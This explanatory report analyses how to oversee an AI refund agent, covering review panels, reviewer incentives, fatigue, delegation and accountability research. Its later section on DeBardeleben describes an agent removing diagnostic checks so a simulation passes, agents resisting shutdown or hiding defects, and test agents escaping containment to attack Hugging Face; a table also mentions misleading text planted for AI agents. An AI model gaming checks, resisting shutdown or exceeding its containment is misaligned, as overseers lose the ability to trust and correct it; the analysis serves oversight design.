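A panel's members can also be AI agents. Several models might judge the same refund claim, with or without reading each other's arguments, and software would then count their answers. Ruan and Zhang cite a survey of 52 designs for groups of AI agents, 68% of which let one agent decide or used a simple plurality vote.

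### Comparison with a named owner

| Form | Who decides | Who answers | Usual speed | Easiest route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One manager | The same manager | Minutes to days | Her boss, or her own targets |
| Review board | A panel, by vote or consensus | The board as a body, or its chair | Weeks to months | Whoever funds it and appoints its members |
| Consent circle | All members, if none objects | All members jointly | One or more meetings | Whoever defines the circle's aim |
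| DAO | Token holders, by vote | Nobody, unless the rules name someone | Days | Buying tokens |
| Panel of affected people | The panel, or the firm it advises | The firm | Weeks | Whoever selects the members and briefs them |
| Panel of AI agents | Software that combines their answers | The deployer | Seconds to minutes | Misleading text in the material that every agent reads |

Four of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees worked at organisations where one person had the power to approve algorithms. The main advantages were fast decisions and a clear chain of command. The drawbacks included narrow knowledge, overwork, conflicts of interest and disruption when that person left. Boards can draw on more kinds of expertise, but they take longer. A finance firm's board might approve a low-risk model almost instantly and take two weeks to a month over a complex one, while approval at one health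 organisation could take over a year. The Oversight Board aims to decide standard cases within 90 days of announcing them and must decide urgent ones within 30 days, which is too slow for handling refunds. None of the interviewees gave a clear threshold for a board's success, and several boards tracked figures such as the number of reviews completed, which do not measure errors.

Majority rule lets a group ignore almost half its members. Consent protects a minority better, because a single reasoned objection stops a proposal. However, it protects only members of the circle, and only from changes. If the current returns policy is unfair to customers with disabilities, it stays in place until the circle agrees on a new one. A member may also find it hard to object on those customers' behalf if the circle has defined its aim as cutting the cost of refunds.

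Groups are no safer from capture than individuals if someone else controls their money. Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and appoints the trustees. It cannot take back what it has already given, but it decides on further funding after reviewing the trust's reports. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta had considered abandoning the board before it renewed the funding in May 2026. Despite depending on Meta's money, the board sharply criticised the company in April 2025 for dismantling its American fact-checking operation, according to CNA's *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*. The retailer's head of customer service has less protection, because her employer can dismiss her.

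### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes. Suppose that a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each member picks the correct option with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half, and the members are right or wrong independently of each other. Then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For a group of *n* members it is

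$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

For three members, this simplifies to 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three members and about 98% of the time with 101. If *p* is below one half, larger groups do worse.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer when errors are rare. A clerk who approves everything the refund agent does is right on 98% of claims, but a hundred such clerks would catch none of its errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a later version of the theorem that avoids this problem by requiring each member to be right more than half the time in each possible state of the world. A reviewer must therefore catch more than half of the agent's errors and wrongly override fewer than half of its correct decisions.

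### Three reviewers for the refund agent

Suppose three reviewers independently check all 10,000 of the agent's decisions, 200 of which are wrong. Like the single reviewer who left 178 errors, each catches 60% of the wrong decisions and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct ones. Under majority rule, at least two reviewers must agree to overturn a decision. The panel then catches 64.8% of the errors, missing about 70, and wrongly overturns about three correct decisions, which leaves about 73 wrong decisions. If any one reviewer can overturn the agent, the panel misses only about 13 errors but wrongly overturns about 291 correct decisions. The total of 304 is more than the 200 that would remain without review.

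| Who can overturn the agent | Errors missed | Correct decisions spoiled | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no review) | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| One reviewer working alone | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| Two or more of three | 70 | 3 | 73 |
| Any one of three | 13 | 291 | 304 |
| Only all three together | 157 | 0 | 157 |

These totals count both kinds of error equally. Compared with majority rule, letting any one member overturn the agent catches about 58 more errors but reverses about 288 more correct decisions. It is the better rule only if a missed error does, on average, more than five times as much harm as a wrongly reversed decision. A bank trying to stop large transfers to fraudsters might accept that trade-off, but a retailer handling £40 refunds probably would not.

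The effect of a consensus rule depends on what happens when the panel fails to agree. If the agent's decision stands unless all three reviewers vote to change it, 157 errors remain. If a single reviewer's objection reverses the decision, 304 errors remain. A sociocratic circle would discuss the objection before deciding, which avoids the automatic reversal but takes more time.

Majority rule leaves about 105 fewer errors than a single reviewer, and about 95 of those errors would have come from the single reviewer changing correct decisions. The retailer could therefore get nearly half the benefit cheaply by having a second clerk confirm each change the first proposes. The first clerk would propose about 218 changes, and if the second judged them independently, 129 errors would remain.

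A full panel takes far more staff time. At five minutes per claim, three reviews of every decision would take 2,500 hours a week, the work of more than 60 full-time clerks. Calling in the third reviewer only when the first two disagree gives the same result as a three-way vote and cuts the time to about 1,700 hours. Reviewers may put in less effort when they know that someone else is checking the same claim. But if their errors stayed independent and their wrong override rate stayed at 1%, the panel would still do better than the original reviewer until each member's catch rate fell to about 22%.

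### Correlated errors

The assumption that the reviewers err independently is much less secure. If all three always make the same mistakes, the total returns to 178 errors whichever rule they use. If they always agree on a random half of the claims and judge the other half independently, majority rule leaves about 126 errors.

Secret voting prevents one member's vote from influencing another's, but their errors can still have common causes, such as the same training or the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors, and the members of many expert panels, respond to shared evidence and have no separate access to the truth. If a customer's photograph makes an old tear in a jacket look new, it will probably mislead all three clerks. Showing the photograph to a fourth clerk would add little, but asking the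 courier about the state of the parcel might settle the question.

Shared evidence also limits what a larger panel can achieve. Suppose the file leads most people to the right answer on 70% of the agent's errors and misleads most people on the rest. As the panel grows, its catch rate approaches 70% and goes no higher, under the assumptions of a third version of the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

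AI panels are especially prone to this problem because their members often share training data and biases. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe agents that converge on the same wrong reasoning and outvote a minority that is right. Having another model compare the agents' arguments where they diverged produced more correct answers than counting votes.

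Deliberation can make people's errors more correlated too, because members who pool their information end up relying on the same sources, but it usually also improves their judgement. Suppose that discussion always brings the three clerks to a single view, with a joint catch rate of 80% and a wrong override rate still at 1%. They would leave 138 errors, nearly twice as many as if they voted without discussion. To match the vote, discussion would also have to reduce the wrong override rate to about 0.34%. This is possible, since colleagues can point out that a clerk has misread the returns policy. The retailer could test whether discussion improves on voting by having each clerk record a verdict beforehand and comparing the group's final decisions with the majority of those verdicts.

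### Who answers for a shared decision

Critics object that shared decisions leave nobody answerable. When three clerks vote unanimously, each can truthfully say that her vote made no difference. If Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are right that people take less care when they can legitimately avoid blame, shared decisions could lead to more errors as well as make errors harder to punish.

In some consensus groups, a member who disagrees can "step aside" and let a proposal pass. *Consenting, Objecting and Stepping-Aside*, a post on Sociocracy For All's forum, rejects this practice because that member does not share responsibility for the decision and can later say "I told you so". Under consent decision-making, everyone who did not object shares the responsibility. But the circle is accountable in Bovens's sense only if someone outside it, or a wider group of members, can question it and impose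 consequences.

A group can be held accountable as a single body, as when a finance director disbands a panel that performs badly. Meta's Oversight Board explains its decisions collectively, in writing, but its members face few personal consequences for a poor judgement. The board does not name the five panellists when it publishes a decision, and it can consider removing a member only for breaking the code of conduct. These rules protect members from threats and from pressure by Meta, so making them more accountable as individuals would make the board somewhat less independent.

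A panel can also be held accountable through its chair, who explains its decisions to the audit committee and can lose the post. This is fair only if she has some control over the panel, such as the power to choose its members or order a second review. Otherwise she is like the operators Elish describes, who took the blame for systems they barely controlled.

The retailer could also keep a private record of each vote. The auditor could then re-decide a sample of claims and use the record to estimate each clerk's catch rate and wrong override rate. This makes individual blame easier to assign than in a long chain of contributors.

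A chair who answers only to the group's members may have little to fear from them. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, model a group that shares a fixed cost and lets one member, the centre, decide for the rest. When one member leaves a group of *m*, the centre's share of the cost *κ* rises by *κ*/[*m*(*m* − 1)], which becomes very small in a large group. The threat of leaving stops the centre from exploiting a member only if

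$$m(m-1)\le\frac{\alpha\,\kappa\,\delta^{L}}{d\,(1-\delta^{L})}$$

Here *d* is what the centre gains per round by exploiting one member, *α* is the chance that the member notices and leaves, *L* is the number of rounds for which members must stay, and *δ* is the chance that the arrangement continues after each round. For example, several small retailers might let one of them run a joint refund desk that costs £100,000 a year. The leader could gain £10,000 a year by cheating one member, who has a 50% chance of noticing and leaving at the end of the year, and the arrangement has a 90% chance of continuing each year. The threat of members leaving would then deter cheating in groups of up to seven retailers. Larger groups would also need other safeguards, such as audits or legal penalties.

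### Combining a panel with an owner

Three of the eight organisations with boards in Hadley and colleagues' interviews also gave one person the power to approve algorithms. Sociocracy For All's *Policy and Operations* recommends a simple way to divide work between a group and an individual. A circle agrees on general policy by consent, and whoever holds the relevant role makes single decisions within it. The guide concedes that progress would otherwise be painfully slow.

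A panel of finance, customer service and legal staff, with a few customers, could meet every quarter to set the refund agent's £200 limit, daily cap and highest acceptable error rate. The head of customer service would run the agent within those limits and report its results to the panel, and could suspend it without waiting for a meeting. The auditor would give the panel an independent estimate of the error rate. The panel's chair would answer to the audit committee if the agent overpaid because the daily cap was too high, while the head of customer service would answer for overpayments caused by a faulty instruction that nobody had corrected.

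The panel could also use different rules for different decisions. It might let any one member order a temporary suspension but require everyone's consent to raise a spending limit. Letting one member act alone would cause some unnecessary and expensive suspensions, so the panel should review each one within a day or two.

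## What theory predicts about overseeing AI agents

Whether an owner or a panel governs the refund agent, someone has to check its decisions, and the better the agent gets, the fewer errors a reviewer finds. A reviewer who approves everything unread can then have a record almost as good as that of a colleague who reads every file. Economists would call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another to do work but cannot observe how much effort the other makes. Here the principal is the retailer and the other party is the human reviewer.

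### Paying someone to check a system that is usually right

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that as an AI system makes fewer errors, an employer must pay more to keep human reviewers attentive. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might respond by delaying adoption of the better system, dropping the review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged, even when people and AI together would produce the best results.

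A simple example shows why the reviewer's reward must rise as errors become rarer. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at 1 euro and finds every error, and the retailer pays her only for errors she catches. At a 2% error rate, she must check 50 claims, on average, to find one error, so the reward per error must be at least 50 euros. At 0.2%, it must be at least 500 euros. If a careful check finds only 60% of errors, the minimum rewards rise to about 83 and 833 euros.

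The retailer's total bill is 10,000 euros at both error rates, because it pays 50 euros for each of 200 errors or 500 euros for each of 20. The bill is larger if the retailer instead pays a fixed sum for every correct decision, whether the clerk corrected an error or the decision was already right. At a 2% error rate, a careless clerk still collects this sum on 98% of claims, so care earns her only the remaining 2%. The sum must again be 50 euros, but the retailer now pays it on all 10,000 claims, for a total of 500,000 euros.

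Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of Bastani and Cachon's result. Their reviewer knows the AI's error rate and the payment rule, and chooses how much effort to make. More effort costs her more and gives her a better chance of correcting an error. If her pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, and she cares only about her average earnings and her effort, then sustaining a given level of effort requires an expected payment per task of

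$$\mathbb{E}[W]\ge\frac{C}{e}$$

where *e* is the AI's error rate and *C* is a constant that depends on the effort required. They also prove that more elaborate rules based only on accuracy cannot escape the problem, although the minimum they derive for these grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*e*. When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, 1/*e* rises tenfold but its logarithm rises by only about 60%.

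A bonus for error-free batches is one such rule. At a 2% error rate, a clerk who checks nothing has a 36% chance of an error-free batch of 50 claims, so a bonus of 79 euros per batch is enough to make checking all 50 worthwhile. At a 0.2% error rate, the chance is 90% and the bonus must be 525 euros. Batches of 500 would bring the cost back down to about 1.58 euros per claim, but the clerk would then lose the bonus for a full week's work if she missed a single error. The retailer would also have to decide every claim again to find out whether she had earned the bonus.

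| What the retailer pays for | Minimum payment at 2% errors | Minimum payment at 0.2% errors | Weekly bill for 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each error caught | €50 | €500 | €10,000 at either rate |
| Each correct decision | €50 | €500 | €500,000, rising to €5 million |
| Each error-free batch of 50 | €79 | €525 | About €16,000, rising to €105,000 |

Paying only for caught errors looks best in the table, but the theory leaves out two drawbacks. At a 0.2% error rate, about 20 clerks would share 20 errors a week, so one might earn 1,500 euros and another nothing for the same work. The reviewer in Yin and colleagues' model also never spoils a correct decision, whereas a real clerk who gains 500 euros for a caught error and loses nothing for a false alarm has good reason to challenge anything doubtful. At the same error rate and a 60% catch rate, review does net harm once she wrongly overrides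 more than 0.12% of correct decisions. The retailer would therefore have to deduct some pay for each correct decision she spoils.

Employers more often rely on the threat of a penalty. If the retailer discovered every missed error, the penalty for each would have to cost the clerk the equivalent of 50 euros to motivate checking at a 2% error rate. But an auditor who decides 3,000 of a quarter's 130,000 claims a second time would find only about one in 43 missed errors. The penalty would then have to be about 2,200 euros, or 22,000 euros at a 0.2% error rate, nearly a year's pay at 12 euros an hour. Few firms would dismiss someone over a single missed error, especially since careful clerks miss some too. Pride in the work or fear of embarrassment may make people check more than this calculation predicts, and experiments on incentives can measure how much more.

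### Seeded errors, payment for effort and easier checks

Yin and colleagues' own remedy is for the employer to replace a random share of the AI's outputs with errors for which it already knows the right answer, and to pay the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. Her reward for paying attention then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however few the AI makes. If 5% of the clerk's claims contain a planted error, a 20-euro bonus justifies a 1-euro check whether the agent's own error rate is 2% or 0.2%. Each week, the employer would pay about 10,000 euros in bonuses and would also have to prepare 500 false decisions and make sure that none of them reaches a customer.

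The planted errors must look like real ones. A clerk who learns that they always involve an impossible delivery date will check only the date. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing its past mistakes, which look more natural but are limited in supply. The retailer can also use planted errors to measure the share of errors that clerks catch. If clerks correct 300 of 500, the rate is 60%, give or take about four percentage points. To measure how often clerks wrongly override the AI, the retailer would also need to include some decisions it knows are right.

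In tests, their method reduced the budget needed for a given level of statistical precision by about 80% on opinion-poll data and about 70% on protein data. However, they calculated the reviewers' effort from the model rather than observing it in people. They also aimed to estimate overall statistics from many labels, whereas the retailer needs to correct individual decisions.

If the retailer could see effort directly, it could pay 1 euro for each real check at any error rate. In practice it sees only signs of effort, such as whether the clerk opened the customer's photograph and how long the file stayed on her screen. She can produce both without thinking about the claim. A short written reason is harder to fake, but it takes longer to produce and someone has to read it.

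In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon advises making inspection faster and easier, for example with AI tools that help people audit other AI output. If better software cut the effort of a check to 20 cents, the reward for a caught error at a 2% error rate could fall from 50 to 10 euros. He also values workers who can tell which tasks the AI handles well. Suppose that 180 of the refund agent's 200 errors occur in 1,000 claims about damaged goods. The error rate in that group is 18%, so a reward of 5.60 euros is enough even without the better software. By checking only those claims, the retailer avoids nine-tenths of the checks and accepts the other 20 errors.

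Even with better incentives, checks find few errors when errors are rare. If each check costs 1 euro and the error rate is 0.2%, a perfectly conscientious clerk spends 500 euros' worth of effort for each error she finds. Checking a claim is worthwhile only if the chance of an error times the harm it would do exceeds the cost of the check. If an error does 40 euros of harm, a 1-euro check is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 2.5%. A retailer can therefore sensibly drop the review for small refunds, provided it counts the harm to customers it wrongly refuses as well as its own losses.

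### A reviewer whose attention runs out

Reviewers can also fail when they are trying their best. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models an approval gate for a coding agent whose human reviewer gets tired. A language model gives each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold go to the reviewer while the rest proceed automatically. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that she stops a dangerous action, depends on how many actions she has already reviewed:

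$$r(\ell)=\max\{0.2,\;1-0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell-C)\}$$

Here *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews. The share of dangerous actions she stops then falls to half by the 50th review and to a fifth from the 65th onwards.

Turan labelled 83 of 125 agent actions, such as deleting files or deploying software, as needing approval or a block, then applied the formula to all 125. Escalating too few actions lets dangerous ones run automatically, while escalating too many exhausts the reviewer before she sees some of the dangerous ones.

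| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a model with no human subjects. Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires and proposes a study of real reviewers to measure it. The failure rates are high partly because he chose hard cases, which the risk scores sorted badly, so the general pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

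The pattern also depends on the order of the queue, because in the formula a review can harm only the reviews that come after it. If the clerk took the riskiest cases first, adding safer ones at the end would not make her miss errors in the earlier ones, and she might catch a few more. A coding agent's actions often cannot be held and sorted this way, because each depends on the one before, but refund claims can usually wait a few hours. The formula leaves out recovery after a break. The retailer could also add a second clerk. Its approval gate sends one clerk about 100 large claims a day, and if each clerk's capacity were 50, splitting the claims equally would keep both fully reliable without letting any more through unchecked.

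A reviewer may also pay too little attention because she overrates the system. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time between doing each project well and completing more projects. A more capable AI improves their joint results if she judges its ability correctly, and improves them more slowly if she underrates it. If she overrates it, she cuts her own effort too far, and over some range a more capable AI makes the joint results worse. Telling clerks the error rates that the auditor finds, by type of claim, would address overrating directly and takes little extra work if the audit is already taking place. This result also comes from a model, and Qi and Wang do not estimate how often workers overrate AI.

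The general concern predates current AI agents. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes earlier work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues on how to divide authority between people and AI, given that giving AI too much authority can weaken people's motivation.

### Adjusting an agent's authority as evidence arrives

If attention is scarce, the retailer needs a rule for how much the agent may do unsupervised. The simplest rules are a fixed limit and a confidence threshold, which lets the agent act alone whenever it reports enough confidence. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) proposes continually revising the agent's authority as evidence about its quality comes in.

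The setting is financial. At each step, the organisation has a recommendation from the AI and another from a method that it has already validated, and combines them as

$$u^{\text{Exec}}=\alpha\,u^{\text{AI}}+(1-\alpha)\,u^{\text{Ref}}$$

The weight *α* is 0 when the organisation ignores the AI and 1 when it follows the AI completely. Dixon's policy sets *α* by updating its estimates of conditions it cannot observe directly and planning several steps ahead. It treats the AI's reported confidence as separate from its tested reliability, because a system can report high confidence and still be wrong. An organisation can give the AI's advice a weight of 60% when it sets an investment portfolio, but it must either pay or refuse a refund. For the refund agent, *α* might therefore be the share of claims that the agent decides without review.

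In simulations, Dixon compared this policy with five others, including static delegation, a confidence threshold and Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls the AI's recommendation towards the validated one. The adaptive policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good, while Bayesian shrinkage did best when the AI stayed poor.

The adaptive policy did well largely because of the measure used. Dixon scored all six policies on "governance utility", which the adaptive policy is designed to maximise and the simpler rules are not. A policy that maximised it exactly would, on average, score at least as well as any other with the same information and options. The adaptive policy only approximates the maximum, which helps explain how a simple rule could beat it. That loss is therefore more informative than the adaptive policy's wins, and suggests that a retailer with a bad agent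 should simply rely on the agent less. In a replay of historical markets, where investment returns provide a more independent test, Dixon reports only that the adaptive policy remained competitive. A fairer comparison for the retailer would count wrong refunds and the money lost on them.

Confidence thresholds may also work better than Dixon's ranking suggests. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy in their setting was to automate the cases the AI was confident about and give the uncertain ones to people. Also showing those people the AI's prediction added almost no benefit. Such a threshold works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy, which the retailer can test by auditing some of the claims its agent was most confident about.

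### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga's impossibility theorem addresses whether anyone can fairly be held accountable for the errors that the earlier models describe. Under the theorem, no accountability scheme can meet all four of their conditions once autonomy exceeds a level called the "Accountability Horizon". The conditions cover causation, foreseeability, non-trivial shares of responsibility and full allocation.

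The theorem applies to a feedback loop containing at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a refund agent might adapt to a clerk's corrections while the clerk adapts to its decisions. Each agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how much of its action falls outside what people would approve, and the other measures how much of its belief its supervisor cannot infer from the available information. If these numbers are 0.8 and 0.75, the agent's autonomy is 0.6.

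Let *Λ* be the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in the loop, and *k* the number of people and agents in the smallest such loop. The proof first identifies an outcome that only members of the loop can influence, so that nobody outside can bear any responsibility for it. It then shows that no member could have predicted this outcome with a probability above 1 − *Λ*, because every prediction depends on an AI agent whose behaviour is partly hidden. Since nobody's share may exceed what he or she could foresee, the shares add up to at most *k*(1 − *Λ*). They must also add up to 1, which is impossible if

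$$\Lambda>1-\frac{1}{k}$$

With one clerk and one agent, the threshold is an autonomy of 0.5. At 0.6, the clerk and the agent can each bear at most 0.4 of the responsibility, leaving 0.2 that the scheme cannot assign to anyone. The threshold rises to about 0.67 with three members and 0.9 with ten.

The proof also assumes that each agent's behaviour is roughly a mixture of following people's wishes and acting on its own private information, and that the feedback settles into a single stable pattern. Finally, it assumes that a member can foresee an outcome to some degree if, and only if, he or she affects it. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the mathematics on 3,000 artificial networks. They did not measure autonomy in any working organisation, but they say that doing so is the next step.

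The theorem does not apply to many organisations because they have no such loop. If the refund agent proposes a decision, the clerk accepts or rejects it, and the agent does not react to her within the same decision, responsibility can still be assigned at any level of autonomy. A firm can often avoid the loop by updating its agent only between decisions. Agents that negotiate with staff, or keep trying new approaches after each refusal, are closer to what the theorem describes.

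The assumption that nobody outside the loop influences the outcome also fails in real firms. The head of customer service may never handle a claim, but her instructions affect what both the clerk and the agent do. Because she helps cause the outcome, she can bear part of the responsibility that the proof leaves unassigned.

The limit on foreseeability is also much stricter than ordinary ideas of blame. Suppose a simple machine wrongly refuses 2% of claims, and everyone involved knows it. For any one claim, each person can foresee a wrongful refusal with a probability of only 2%, so no one may bear more than 2% of the responsibility for it. Assigning all the responsibility would take at least 50 people, even though the machine has no autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that fair schemes exist below the threshold assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is often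 untrue for rare errors. Most people would instead ask whether the retailer could foresee that some customers would be wrongly refused, which it plainly could.

Under strict liability, the deployer pays for the harm even if it was not careless. The theorem does not apply here because strict liability, like consumer law, drops the foreseeability condition. It keeps the other three conditions, since the retailer helped cause the harm by using the agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga allow for this choice in their trilemma, in which an organisation must give up high autonomy, full allocation of responsibility, or the requirement that each person's share reflect what they caused and could foresee. They also note that courts already hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that cannot be divided, which would help when the loop includes two firms.

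Under strict liability, a careful deployer sometimes pays for harm it could not have prevented. The rule's effect on errors depends on how much of the harm the deployer pays for. If only one in four wrongly refused customers complains, the retailer bears about a quarter of the cost and has too little reason to fix its agent. The theorem contains no error rate, so it cannot predict whether organisations above the horizon make more mistakes.

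### Sanctions that reach an agent only from outside

Strict liability puts pressure on the retailer, not on the agent that reads the claim. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this difference matters because an AI agent has no career to protect. A person who misuses authority may lose a job or a reputation, and knowing this affects what the person does beforehand. After an AI agent fails, its operators can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but the prospect of these measures does not restrain the agent when it acts.

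DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent that has to get a failing physics simulation to finish. It could do this by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, which would hide a real fault in the physics. A scientist would know that this shortcut could damage her own future. The agent might predict the same scientific damage and still take the shortcut if the deployment rewards finishing strongly enough.

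He applies the argument to July's attack on Hugging Face, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. He says they were still pursuing the task they had been given. OpenAI's staff had instructed them to attempt advanced attacks, made them less likely to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed. Sanctions could have influenced those staff decisions, but not each action the agents took.

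DeBardeleben warns that giving an agent something to lose, such as its continued operation, could backfire, because an agent that values its survival may hide its defects or resist being shut down. Employees also hide mistakes when they fear punishment, but a manager can usually suspend them without having to overcome technical resistance.

The best reply to this argument is that agents do not need to fear consequences, because firms have more direct ways to control them. We already regulate the companies that make and use autopilots and medical devices instead of holding the devices accountable. The retailer cannot rewrite a clerk's habits, so it relies partly on her fear of dismissal, which does little to prevent honest misreadings of the returns policy. By contrast, the retailer can test a new version of the agent on 10,000 old claims before any customer uses it, and can replace every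 copy in an afternoon. A cap in the payment system also takes effect before harm occurs, so it does not depend on deterrence.

DeBardeleben accepts much of this reply but argues that liability must lead firms to set up controls before the agent acts, since otherwise it only determines who pays afterwards. Setting up those controls depends on people inside the firm, whose own incentives may be weak for the reasons Bastani and Cachon give. He recommends that the process that proposes an action never be its only approver and auditor. However, if the approver is another copy of the same model, it may make the same mistakes. He would also match the controls to what an agent can change and how hard the change is to undo, so an agent that only summarises refund claims would need far less independent checking than one that pays them.

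## Experiments that make people answerable for their decisions

Reviewers who gain little from checking have reason to check less. Making them answer for what they miss is one way to change that. Researchers can test this by holding some people accountable but not others and comparing their errors.

### Flight simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made people answerable for their decisions in flight simulations with an imperfect automated aid. People who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, according to Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues in *Check the box!* (2023). Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reports that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors. Skitka, in *Automation*, defines an omission error as missing a problem because the aid failed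 to detect it, and a commission error as following the aid without checking other information, or despite contrary information. For example, a refund clerk makes an omission error if she misses a fraud that the AI agent did not flag, and a commission error if she confirms the agent's refusal although the courier's record shows that the parcel came back in time.

The benefit came from holding people accountable for accuracy or overall performance. A retailer that judges its clerks by how many claims they finish per hour holds them accountable for speed instead, which could easily make them check less.

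By contrast, imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance in *Automation bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The pilots, who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, completed simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. After seeing the main result, the researchers ran a further analysis and found that pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

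This second finding is a correlation. Mosier and colleagues did not randomly assign pilots to feel accountable, and a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check her instruments without either causing the other. Researchers who search their data after a null result are also more likely to find a chance pattern. The finding still suggests a useful hypothesis about why the instruction failed. Airline pilots already answer to employers and regulators for their flying, so a researcher's request may add little. If so, making people accountable would help most where they feel little accountability to begin with, as students in a laboratory probably do.

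In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported on two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit. Those who "perceived themselves as accountable" for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias. It is unclear from that wording whether the researchers had held these participants accountable or the participants felt accountable anyway. Only the first would show that a firm can reduce automation bias by holding people accountable.

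Laboratory studies may also understate the effect of accountability. Kupfer and colleagues point out that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found it hard to create an unaccountable comparison group, because people in experiments expect someone to evaluate them. Wilkins tried to avoid this problem in a study of 40 people who played a simulation game with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures: the resources they shared, their own score and the partner's score. Their combined score, the measure closest to what an employer would care about, did not differ significantly. His comparison group also had an unusual reason to slack off, since few employees believe that nobody is recording their work.

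### The audience and the timing

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias in social judgements and choices, when it has no effect, and when it makes bias worse. They argue that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

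Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement and choice. He added that for accountability to help, people need to respect the audience and must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the importance of audience and timing by asking 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend their views in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose views they did not know. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and the other half afterwards.

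People who knew the politics of the person they had to answer to moved their own stated views towards that person's. People who did not know thought in more complex ways if they had not yet taken a position. If they had, they spent most of their effort justifying what they had said. Tetlock and colleagues scored complexity on a scale where 1 was a one-sided answer, 3 recognised two sides, and 5 also related the two sides to each other. They did not score correctness because their questions had no agreed right answers, and a clerk can see both sides of a refund claim and still decide it wrongly.

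The experiment suggests how a retailer could get accountability wrong. If the clerk answers to a manager who plainly wants fewer refunds, she can please him by confirming every refusal. If she has to explain her decisions only after a customer complains, she will look for reasons why she was right. Wilkins doubts that the ideal conditions are realistic, because most employees know who will judge them and what that person wants. An internal auditor could come close by telling the clerks in advance that she will decide a few randomly chosen claims herself, without looking at the outcome, and then discuss them with the clerks. The clerks would then know that she wants the right answer but not what she thinks it is.

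An owner's accountability can also lead to worse decisions. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A head of customer service who chose the refund agent and must defend it every month to a doubtful finance director is in a similar position. She may keep a bad agent running because suspending it would look like admitting a mistake. The retailer can reduce this risk by also letting someone else suspend the agent, and by treating a prompt suspension as good management. Researchers have also linked accountability to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations (Hall, 2015).

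### Process and outcome accountability

People under process accountability have to justify how they made a decision, while people under outcome accountability are judged on how it turned out. A clerk who approves everything unread looks nearly as good as a careful colleague if they are judged only on outcomes. An auditor who asks the clerk what evidence she considered will soon catch her, but the clerk can learn to fake the signs of a careful process.

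Experimental psychologists have tended to favour process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the research that emphasises its benefits and identifies blind spots in that work. Kupfer and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s in which people performed better when they answered for the process but not when they answered for the outcome.

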